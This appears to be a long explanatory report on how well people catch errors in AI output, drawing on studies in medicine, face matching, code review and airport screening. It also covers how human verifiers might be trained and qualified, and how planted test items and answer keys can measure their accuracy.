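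The participants who judged first could detect murmurs unaided about as accurately at the end as at the beginning, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. These participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. With 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors in a real clinic would also have other information about the patient to support their first judgement.

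Researchers have also studied this problem in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher had 129 online participants judge 78 pairs of faces, then see a simulated recognition system's answer and judge again. The system was wrong on six pairs, and participants knew that it was right 92.3% of the time.

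Seeing the system's verdict raised people's accuracy overall, but on average they still scored lower than the system would have alone. When the verdict was wrong, their second answers were less accurate than their first, so judging the photographs before seeing the verdict did not prevent this. However, the photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, before the verdict appeared, and participants could not look at them again. A verifier who can reopen the file might keep a correct answer more often. Hua and colleagues also chose their six planted errors from the pairs closest to the real software's decision threshold, which were probably difficult for people as well.

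### Faces, posts and customers

One study of face matching gave a less discouraging result. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a real recognition model that was about 93% accurate, and kept its natural errors. The 94 participants, recruited through universities, saw the same model under different labels, which gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown.

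Under the 95% label, the odds of a correct answer were about one seventh as high when the model was wrong as when it was right. Odds can exaggerate a difference. For an average participant and an average pair of faces, the estimates of Kokje and colleagues correspond to about 95% correct answers when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. Under the 70% label, accuracy when the model was wrong rises to about 79%. People caught most of the model's errors, and caught a few more when they believed it was less reliable.

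Part of the gap between right and wrong verdicts probably arises because people and recognition software tend to struggle with the same pairs of photographs. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, planted no errors and used software that made none on their 160 pairs. They told participants that the software had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs, but no participant matched its perfect score. Because the software made no errors, every disagreement with it was a false alarm.

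Participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff who did this work for a living. The staff use software to search for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software shows the eight most similar faces from a database of over a million, and a reviewer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In the test, half the lists contained a true match, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

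The 24 passport reviewers were right on 48.1% of the lists, untrained people on 47.6%, and seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, on 69.1%. The reviewers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, so practice alone had not made them better than novices. Length of service did not predict accuracy. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%.

These percentages combine two kinds of mistake. A reviewer who picks the wrong face has accepted a false match, and one who picks nobody may have missed a fraud. The specialists picked fewer wrong faces but missed about as many true matches as everyone else. The figures are also old. Recognition software has improved since 2015, but that does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier, because searching a huge database often turns up strangers who look alike. White and colleagues expect detection to be worse in real work,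 where fraud is rare (they cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400).

Content moderation is a much larger checking operation, but it is hard to judge from a single error rate. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. That figure combines posts wrongly removed with posts wrongly left up. Facebook's reviewers also handled user complaints as well as software flags, so the figure doesn't measure how well people check AI.

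Before companies that make DNA to order ship a sequence taken from a dangerous pathogen, their staff may check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, compared people and AI models on 41 customer profiles. The checks included whether the customer worked at the stated institution and whether either appeared on a sanctions list. People correctly decided whether to raise a flag 89.0% of the time, and the best AI model did so 90.2% of the time. With so few profiles, this difference is too small to show that either was more accurate.

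The human baseline was two of the paper's authors, who had worked on customer screening but had no specific training for the test. They gathered the information themselves and did not check AI output. The 89.0% therefore measures how well two knowledgeable people did the original task, not how many AI errors a person would stop.

Acelas and colleagues recommend that an AI gather the information and a person decide whether to ship the order. The person's decision took a little over a minute per customer, but they did not test its accuracy. In a separate trial, 8 of 10 AI set-ups mistook an invented customer, a fake laboratory, for a real Belgian company with a similar web address. A reviewer would then have received accurate information about the wrong company. Nobody has shown how often a reviewer would notice this mistake in a minute.

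### Comparing the results

The table gives each study's base rate next to its result. If a study reports only overall accuracy, the result is not a catch rate.

| Study | People and task | AI outputs that were wrong | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers approving commands | One planted command per session | Stopped 13.6% | Not their own code; no false-alarm rate |
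| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers reviewing code | One third silently, one third visibly | Fixed 39% of silent defects | Six short tasks of very uneven difficulty |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees supervising a web agent | Natural errors, rate not fixed | 16 of 31 final results wrong | Very small; mixes agent and human failures |
| Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project | 20 doctors editing replies to patients | 22% | Corrected about 33% | Only four errors; no unaided group |
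| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and students judging heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | 81% accurate at first; 58% when the AI was always wrong | Abrupt, artificial failure |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 volunteers matching faces | 7.7% | Less accurate than the system alone | Photographs vanished before the AI's answer |
| Kokje and colleagues | 94 participants matching faces | About 7% | Caught roughly 73–79% | No professionals |
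| Mueller and colleagues | Londoners matching faces | None | Nobody matched the software's perfect score | Measures false alarms only |
| White and colleagues | 24 passport reviewers checking lists of faces | Half the lists had no true match | 48.1% accurate | Old software; fraud far too common |
| Acelas and colleagues | Two authors screening DNA customers | Not applicable | 89.0% accurate | They did not check AI output |

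Four studies tested people on a known number of planted errors: the commands, the silent defects, the replies to patients and the last block of heart sounds. The average catch rate is 36% if each study counts equally and 28% if each error counts equally. The second average is lower because Anthropic's testers supplied more than 60% of the errors. Both averages combine different groups of verifiers, so neither describes any actual group.

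Difficulty alone can produce very large differences in catch rates. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another task, although both groups had similar skills and used the same agent. If the researchers had chosen six tasks like the first, they would have reported fairly effective oversight. Yet difficulty doesn't explain all the variation in the table, since the lowest catch rate was for commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

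The base rate differs just as much. A tester might answer dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one, while in the last block of heart sounds every AI answer was wrong. Mueller and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that found the low-prevalence effect without AI. People missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

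Incentives are harder to adjust for because they could bias the results in either direction. A participant who approves a bad command in an experiment loses nothing. One of the programmers said of the Python exercises, "These tasks felt low stakes", and admitted to putting in less effort. At work, a mistake can harm a patient or end a career, which should encourage care. But workers also have deadlines and other duties, and an employer may reward them for speed. Nobody can tell from a laboratory study which effect would be larger.

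People also behave differently when they suspect a trap. The programmers saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may account for some of the improvement. But if suspicion accounts for much of it, the 51% came from people looking for planted errors, and the 28% is probably closer to ordinary work. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but had no reason to look for dangerous commands in particular. Participants in the face-matching studies knew from the start that the software could be wrong, and in one study they knew exactly how often.

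Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than its headline figure, because the same errors and working conditions apply to both sides. Anthropic's testers and its classifier judged identical commands, so the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the classifier's 89% is good evidence that the classifier was better at stopping that set. The 13.6% is much weaker evidence about developers in general. The passport study likewise gives good reason to doubt that years of checking faces improve a reviewer, though it doesn't show that passport staff at work are wrong on exactly half their lists.

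An employer that wants to know how many errors get through therefore has to measure its own verifiers on its own system's errors. Published figures are still useful for testing a plan. If a safety case depends on reviewers catching nine errors in ten, none of the catch rates in the table supports it. At the rate found for replies to patients, reviewers would let through 67 of every 100 errors, rather than the 10 that the safety case assumes.

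## Training and qualifying a verifier

Training can raise a verifier's catch rate, but some professional courses have made no measurable difference, even when nearly all participants felt they had improved. The older trades don't rely on a course alone. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the federal government's audit office, new US airport screeners spend 40 hours in a classroom and another 60 learning on the job, and they also have to get through certification tests before they start work. After that, they have training and a proficiency review every year.

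A similar programme for verifiers of AI output would have six steps. For a doctor who is going to check AI-drafted replies to patients, they might look like this:

1. Subject knowledge: the doctor can answer the messages without help.
2. The AI's typical errors: the doctor studies faulty drafts from the same system, such as replies that leave out a question about chest pain.
3. Practice on known cases: the doctor judges drafts that already have an agreed verdict, and finds out after each one whether the judgement was right.
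4. Practice at a realistic base rate: faulty drafts become as rare as they are in the clinic.
5. A qualifying test: the doctor judges a new set of drafts and has to reach a pass mark.
6. Supervised live work: a colleague re-checks the doctor's verdicts before the replies go out.

The evidence for these steps comes from several trades, and it is much better for some than for others.

### Subject knowledge

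Exam markers in England have on average taught for 20 years and marked for 10, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from the exam regulator Ofqual. Even so, each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before marking begins.

Experience gives some protection against bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

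The two groups looked almost equally good until the AI's suggestions were wrong, so an employer should also test people without the AI. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion, so training can only start with subject knowledge and has to cover more.

### General lessons about AI

AI literacy courses teach what AI systems can do, how to prompt them and why people should question their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. About 70%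 of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

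The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but it may have helped. Every doctor in the trial had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The 14-point gap may overstate the harm from bad advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much correct advice helped the other doctors on the same three cases.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether specific cues about accuracy would help doctors who had already had AI training. The 72 doctors each received six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three different language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. Doctors who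 saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. If the light accounted for most of the benefit, the improvement came from a second automated check rather than from anything the doctors had learned, and it would disappear when the light was wrong or missing.

A warning takes far fewer resources than a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples according to whether dark or light cells were more common. They first had to show in a practice round that they could apply this rule. A simulated AI then suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. Its ten errors were all on the same kind of sample, one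 with a 60/40 mix of colours. Finally, participants sorted 25 more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
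| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging, but the third used the same warning as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. People without AI did far better than either group that had it.

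Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. That may be good advice, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was gone, but the evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI and the warned group did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

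In the first experiment, people who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. They had a fair idea of how often it failed but still followed many of its errors. A verifier also needs to know which outputs are likely to be wrong. In these experiments, every error was on one kind of sample, but the researchers did not test the effect of telling people this.

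### Practice on specific errors

Some of the strongest evidence that practice helps comes from airport X-ray screening. Researchers followed 372 screeners at two mid-size European airports who practised on a computer for about 20 minutes a week over six months. At each airport, one group used an adaptive program that began with weapons and bombs shown from a familiar angle in uncluttered bags, then gave each person harder images as they improved. After every image, the program showed trainees whether their verdict was right and highlighted any threat. The other screeners used conventional programs that had fewer images and did not adjust to the individual.

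Screeners who used the adaptive program improved greatly in the first three months and further by six. Of the two conventional programs, one produced no gain and the other a small one. Homemade bombs were the hardest threat to detect at the start, but after six months with the adaptive program, screeners detected them as well as they detected guns. Hours of training are therefore a poor measure of its value, since about 20 minutes a week produced anything from no improvement to a large one, depending on the program.

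The comparison slightly favours the adaptive program, because the test used the program's screen layout, which its users already knew. The researchers also relied on the security companies' own accounts of how much the other groups had practised. Still, familiarity with the screen would not explain why detection of bombs improved so much more than detection of knives.

Courses in comparing faces have a poorer record. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four courses that government agencies used to train their staff:

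| Course | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement |
| Half a day in person | 204 government staff, with 7 years in the job on average | No improvement |
| Three days in person | 32 British police staff | Better on good-quality photographs, but not on images like those in their casework |

Police staff who had taken a three-day course scored 72% on the casework images, and students who had not taken it scored 71%. Of the people who took the half-day course, 93% believed it had made them more accurate, so an employer who judged that course by their feedback would have kept it.

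All of these courses included exercises with feedback, so feedback alone is not enough. Courses of an hour or half a day left little time for it, and the courses also covered general facial anatomy. A narrower course may do better. *Face matching and metacognition* describes a 15-slide course that teaches people to compare one feature at a time and concentrate on the ears and facial marks. Towler and colleagues found in 2021 that training people on the most informative features raised accuracy by 6%. The gain is small, but a set of slides costs much less than three days of police time.

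Feedback also teaches people how far to trust an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. According to the paper, people rarely get feedback this prompt and clear in ordinary use. A verifier who approves a bad output may likewise never hear about it, so practice on cases with known answers may be the only time verifiers regularly learn what they missed.

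### Catching more errors by rejecting more

A course can raise the catch rate just by making people more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) asked 184 volunteers to judge 32 images of faces, half of them made by AI. Midway through, 95 of them learned to look for flaws such as unnaturally smooth skin or mismatched earrings, while the others had a coffee break.

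| | Trained group | Coffee-break group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made faces that people identified | 79% | 58% |
| Real faces that people called AI-made | 37% | 22% |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 68% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the group averages, was about 1.1 for the trained group and 1.0 for the others. The training may have made people slightly better at telling real and fake faces apart, but mostly it made them more likely to call a face fake.

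Whether that is an improvement depends on the base rate. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were fake, the trained group would, at these rates, catch 21 more of them than the other group but raise about 1,500 more false alarms. A bank worried about fraud might accept this, but a dating site probably wouldn't.

It makes sense for trainees to practise with rare errors before starting live work, but they learn slowly when errors are rare. In a session of 200 items, a trainee meets 100 errors if half the items are wrong, but only two if 1% are. Training can therefore start with frequent errors and make them rarer once the trainee recognises them reliably.

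It is unclear whether this rehearsal prevents the low-prevalence effect. The main tests in the airport and face-matching studies had a threat or a mismatch in about half of the images, so they don't show whether the gains hold when threats and mismatches are rare. Practice at the real rate is still useful because it lets the employer see how someone behaves when nearly every item is fine.

### How long the gains last and whether they transfer

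The gains at the two European airports lasted for the six months of the study, but the screeners were still practising every week. A four-year analysis of 5,717 screeners also found a strong improvement with practice, though those who practised more may have been keener or better supervised. Neither study shows how quickly the skill fades when practice stops. The studies of the courses on faces show even less about this, because researchers tested people immediately afterwards or, for the three-day course, the next day.

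According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, airport screeners need both initial and recurrent practice to reach and keep a high level of detection, and international rules require both. An employer of AI verifiers could require both too, or could test its staff at intervals to find out how fast they forget.

Practice transfers best to errors that resemble the ones people practised on. At the European airports, screeners also became much better at finding threats that were not in the adaptive program, but the researchers had paired each of these with a similar-looking item that was. Smith and colleagues found in 2005 that detection fell sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the familiar ones. Jaeger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of computer-based training for improving detection of Improvised Explosive Devices*,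 concluded that the benefit of training depended heavily on which types of bomb the screeners had practised with.

A doctor who practices catching wrong doses of one medicine in drafts will probably get better at catching wrong doses of another. This practice is much less likely to help the doctor notice an omission, such as a missing question about chest pain.

One way to prepare people for unknown errors is to teach them what correct items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item instead of weapons. They could then search simulated bags effectively, in experiments that included rare or hard-to-predict targets. The method is appealing for checking AI output because nobody knows what errors the next model will make. But permitted items in a bag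 fall into a manageable number of categories, whereas a correct reply to a patient can take almost any form. The method may suit commands from a coding agent better, since most are of a few familiar kinds.

Training material also has to keep up with new threats. A 2020 GAO report found that the US airport security agency had identified 62 potential risks in about four years and changed 40 courses in response to 56 of them. For AI verifiers, an obvious time to review the training is when a new version of the model comes out. The agency also recorded who had completed each course, but completing a course is not evidence of learning, as the 204 staff on the half-day face course showed.

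### The qualifying test

A qualifying test has to be long enough to separate good verifiers from bad ones. If the pass mark is 90%, a trainee needs at least nine correct answers to pass a ten-item test. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a chance of passing of 0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 38%.

| Length of test | Correct answers needed | Person who is right 95% of the time fails | Person who is right 80% of the time passes |
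|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 9 | 9% | 38% |
| 50 items | 45 | 4% | 5% |
| 100 items | 90 | 1% | under 1% |

Retakes make a short test even weaker. The person who is right 80% of the time has a 76% chance of passing at least one of three different ten-item tests, compared with 14% for three 50-item tests. These figures assume that all items are equally difficult and that the answer key is right.

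Even a long test can pass the wrong people if it gives only one score. If five of 50 outputs are faulty, a trainee who approves everything scores exactly 90% and qualifies. Making half of the outputs faulty prevents this, but two very different verifiers can still both score 90%. One stops 20 of the 25 faulty outputs and approves all 25 correct ones. The other stops all 25 faulty outputs but rejects five correct ones. If they kept the same rates on 10,000 live outputs, 100 of them faulty, the first would approve 20 faulty outputs and reject no correct ones, while the second would approve no faulty outputs but reject 1,980 correct ones.

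The test therefore needs separate pass marks for the catch rate and for false alarms, with enough faulty outputs to measure the first and enough correct ones to measure the second. Suppose a trainee must stop at least 80% of the faulty outputs. If the test has five faulty outputs, a trainee whose real catch rate is 60% has a 34% chance of passing, and one whose real rate is 90% has an 8% chance of failing. With 25 faulty outputs, both chances fall to about 3%. Adding more correct outputs would not change either figure.

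Measuring the false alarm rate takes even more test items because the acceptable rate is usually low. If the test has 25 correct outputs and allows one false alarm, a person who wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs passes 27% of the time. With 200 correct outputs and a limit of ten false alarms, that person passes about 1% of the time.

The test items should also be new to the trainee, or the test may only measure memory. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a suitable test of 124 professional screeners. Half of the 128 images contained a prohibited item, and none of those items came from the airport's own training system. A test like this measures whether people can recognise a threat, but not how many they will catch at work, where threats are rare.

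Besides checking what people have learned, a qualifying test can identify those who were already good before training. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with exceptional face-recognition skills were better than others at detecting AI-made faces. Towler and colleagues advise agencies to consider recruiting for aptitude, given how little the courses achieved. A company with many applicants could give the test both before and after training, and so also learn whether the training had worked. It would need two versions of equal difficulty and, ideally, a comparison group that took both without the training.

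### Supervised live work

A new verifier who has passed the test still needs supervision, partly because they may learn very little by working alone. White and colleagues found that the passport reviewers they tested got no better with years of service. Forensic face examiners are more accurate than such reviewers, and Towler and colleagues suggest that mentoring and feedback from senior colleagues may be one reason, though examiners may also have more talent or motivation. Some experimental evidence does support learning from a better colleague. Dowsett and Burton found that weak performers who had worked on face comparisons with strong ones did better in later tests.

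For supervision to work in the same way, the supervisor has to tell the new verifier about their mistakes and explain them, not just correct them before the output is released. A verifier who isn't told what they missed will learn as little as one working alone.

The supervised period is also a poor time to estimate a catch rate. At a base rate of 1%, a new verifier who checks 500 outputs will see about five errors. Someone who catches 60% of errors would catch at least four of those five about a third of the time, and so could easily look excellent. The other 495 outputs are more informative, because they show how often the person rejects good work and whether they understand the rules and can follow them at the speed the job requires.

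## Measuring errors during live work

Once verifiers work alone, their employer no longer learns automatically which errors they miss. It can find out by planting outputs with known errors, by having a second person re-check some of the work, or by waiting for complaints and accidents. Planting gives the most information for the effort, but it can't reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant. With any of these methods, someone needs an answer key to decide which verdicts were wrong.

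### Who writes the answer key

In English school exams, senior examiners write the key by choosing some real answers before marking starts and giving each a "definitive mark". The principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper, often takes part. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that exam boards keep no formal record of who decided each mark.

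Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, tested whether the senior examiner deserves this authority. The study used 10,786 scripts from 724 exam papers. Each script had a definitive mark, and at least five junior examiners had also marked it without seeing that mark. Benton compared both sets of marks with the candidates' results in their other exams. The average correlation was 0.761 for the definitive marks and 0.778 for the average of the junior examiners' marks. The two were almost level in science and mathematics (0.788 and 0.793), but the gap was wider in the group of subjects that included the humanities (0.744 and 0.771).

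This doesn't make any one junior examiner better than the principal, because averaging several people's marks cancels out some of their individual slips. Correlation also doesn't measure whether a whole panel is too generous, since adding three marks to every script leaves the correlation unchanged. Still, the result is a good reason not to let one expert write the key alone when the verdicts need judgement.

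For AI output, two experts could judge each item separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on, with a third deciding any they can't settle. The first two should record their verdicts before talking, since an expert who hears a colleague's opinion first may adopt it. If the three still can't agree whether an output is wrong, it is a poor item for testing anyone else.

The employer should also check the key after using it. Rhead and colleagues point out that when examiners' most common mark differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. Similarly, if nine out of ten good verifiers approve a draft that the key lists as faulty, the draft may contain a very subtle error or no error at all. An expert should recheck the draft before it counts against anyone.

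### How far the experts agree

Raw agreement between two experts is misleading when nearly every output is correct, because two people who approve almost everything will usually agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them rejects. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 AI-drafted replies:

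| | Second doctor rejects | Second doctor approves |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor rejects | 6 | 4 |
| First doctor approves | 4 | 86 |

The two doctors agree on 92 of the 100 drafts. Each rejects 10%, so by chance they would both reject 1% and both approve 81%, agreeing on 82% in total. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which is much less impressive than 92%. A verifier who matched the first doctor on every draft would have a catch rate of only 60% if the second doctor had written the key.

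Kappa also depends on the base rate. If each doctor had rejected half the drafts and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84. An employer therefore shouldn't compare a kappa from live work with one from a test set in which half the items are wrong. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the key is right, because two doctors with the same outdated training may make the same mistake.

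### Serious errors and matters of taste

A catch rate counts every error equally, even though some do far more harm than others. In the example below, two verifiers each check drafts containing five wrong doses and ten wrong phone numbers. The weighted score gives a wrong dose ten times the weight of a wrong phone number.

| | Wrong doses stopped (of 5) | Wrong phone numbers stopped (of 10) | Catch rate | Weighted score |
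|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 2 | 9 | 73% | 48% |
| Verifier B | 5 | 6 | 73% | 93% |

Most clinics would prefer verifier B. But the weight of ten is a value judgement, so the clinic should settle it before anyone sees the scores. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it depends mostly on the five dose errors. With these weights, the 15 errors give about as much precision as seven equally weighted ones. With so few errors, reporting the serious misses separately may be simpler.

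Where good examiners may differ, exam boards set a tolerance, either as a number of marks above or below the definitive mark or as a list of acceptable marks, according to Ofqual's *Quality of marking* (2021). The tolerance can greatly affect how good the marking looks. *Marking consistency metrics: An update* (2018), by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, reviewed international studies, many of which looked at questions worth six marks. On those questions, examiners gave exactly the expected mark 46% to 75% of the time and came within one mark of it 87% to 98% of the time.

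A tolerance can also hide poor marking. On a six-mark question, a band of one mark either side usually covers three of the seven possible marks, so a random mark would fall within it about 43% of the time. The band makes sense for an essay but not for a calculation. In physics, where most questions have a correct answer, examiners matched the definitive mark exactly on 94.7% of the test answers in Rhead and colleagues' 2015 data.

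People who check AI output usually approve or reject each item, so the equivalent of a tolerance is to count either verdict as correct on a borderline item, such as an accurate but rather curt reply.

### Planted items at airports

Threat image projection, the airport version of planting, has five steps:

1. The system stores a library of X-ray images of guns, bombs and other threats.
2. As a passenger's bag passes through the machine, the software projects one of these images into the X-ray of the bag. It has to match the position, colour and brightness to the rest of the picture.
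3. The screener clears the bag or reports a threat.
4. If the screener reports the planted threat, a message explains that it was a test.
5. The system records a hit or a miss, and supervisors use each person's hit rate (the share of planted threats reported) to decide who needs more training.

The same records can improve the test. According to GAO, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses them to replace images that nearly everyone finds and to check whether images that people often miss are unrealistically hard. However, the hit rate doesn't fully measure a screener's performance because it leaves out false alarms.

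### Planted answers in exams

Exam boards call their planted items "seeds". The method is similar, but the items are real candidates' answers:

1. Senior examiners choose the answers and agree on a definitive mark for each.
2. Software mixes them into each examiner's work at unannounced times. Typically, about one answer in 20 is a seed.
3. The examiner marks the seed without seeing the definitive mark.
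4. The software compares the two marks. If the difference is within the tolerance, the examiner carries on. Otherwise the exam board may offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking.
5. The candidate receives the definitive mark, whatever the examiner gave.

The last step prevents a bad mark on a seed from harming the candidate. This safeguard is useful in a system as large as England's, where Ofqual counted more than 17 million scripts and about 73,000 examiner contracts in summer 2025.

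An employer of AI verifiers could likewise plant real outputs in which experts have already found errors. These would be more realistic than invented ones but would take longer to collect. At a base rate of 1%, experts would have to read about 6,000 outputs to find 60 errors, but the employer could then use the same 60 to test every verifier. The planted items should also include correct outputs, as exam seeds include good answers, so that the employer can measure false alarms and a verifier who spots a planted item can't assume it contains an error.

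Seeds also provide national figures on marking accuracy. For the 2018 update, Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from the previous summer, nearly all of them on seeds. They calculated how much examiners' marks on each question tended to differ from the definitive mark, added this up across each qualification, and estimated how often the differences would change a candidate's grade. The chance of receiving the grade that the definitive marks would have produced ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. In every qualification, candidates had at least a 95% chance of being within one grade of that result.

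The 48% figure for English can include grades that were not mistakes, because the calculation allows only one correct mark for each answer, even when two good examiners could defend different ones. The figure also depends on how close together the grade boundaries are, so an exam marked as well as last year's can look worse on this measure because the boundaries have moved closer together.

Rhead and colleagues warn that an exam board could easily improve its figures by using only seeds that are straightforward to mark. For *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 ordinary scripts for each of 23 exam papers. The papers with the most disagreement were largely the same as when disagreement was measured with seeds, which offers some reassurance. Examiners disagreed slightly more than they had on the seeds, which could mean that the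 seeds were a little too easy. But the difference may also have arisen because the examiners were marking eight months after the real exams and no candidate's result depended on them.

Ofqual could repeat the calculation every year. Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency: Ofqual must publish data* that the regulator has published these grade figures only once, in November 2018.

### How planting goes wrong

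**Verifiers may recognise the test.** In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images, in which software had projected a threat onto a bag or onto loose items in a tray. The screeners saw a flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of the images. The share was 65% for trays and 8% for bags.

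Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats on average. If they found all of the unrealistic 34%, they found only about 82% of the rest. That estimate is probably too low, because the people rating the images knew that each contained a planted threat and had just spent an hour learning what flaws to look for. A busy screener would notice fewer flaws.

People can also reveal a test. TSA also sends testers through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. TSA officials had already suspected that the local tests weren't staying secret. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

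A planted AI output might stand out because its writing style is different or because the patient it describes isn't on the clinic's list. An employer can check for this by asking verifiers to mark any item they think is a test. If they mark planted items more often than ordinary ones, the planted items need to look more like ordinary ones.

**Planting errors can make people more alert.** In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another round, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came from Ts seeming more common, not from the feedback alone.

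This is good for safety but makes measurement harder. Suppose 1% of the outputs a verifier checks are wrong, and the employer replaces one output in 20 with a planted error. About 6% of what the verifier sees is now wrong. The measured catch rate may be accurate while the planting continues, but it would be too high for the weeks after the planting stops, so an employer who plants errors for one month a year will learn only how well people check in that month.

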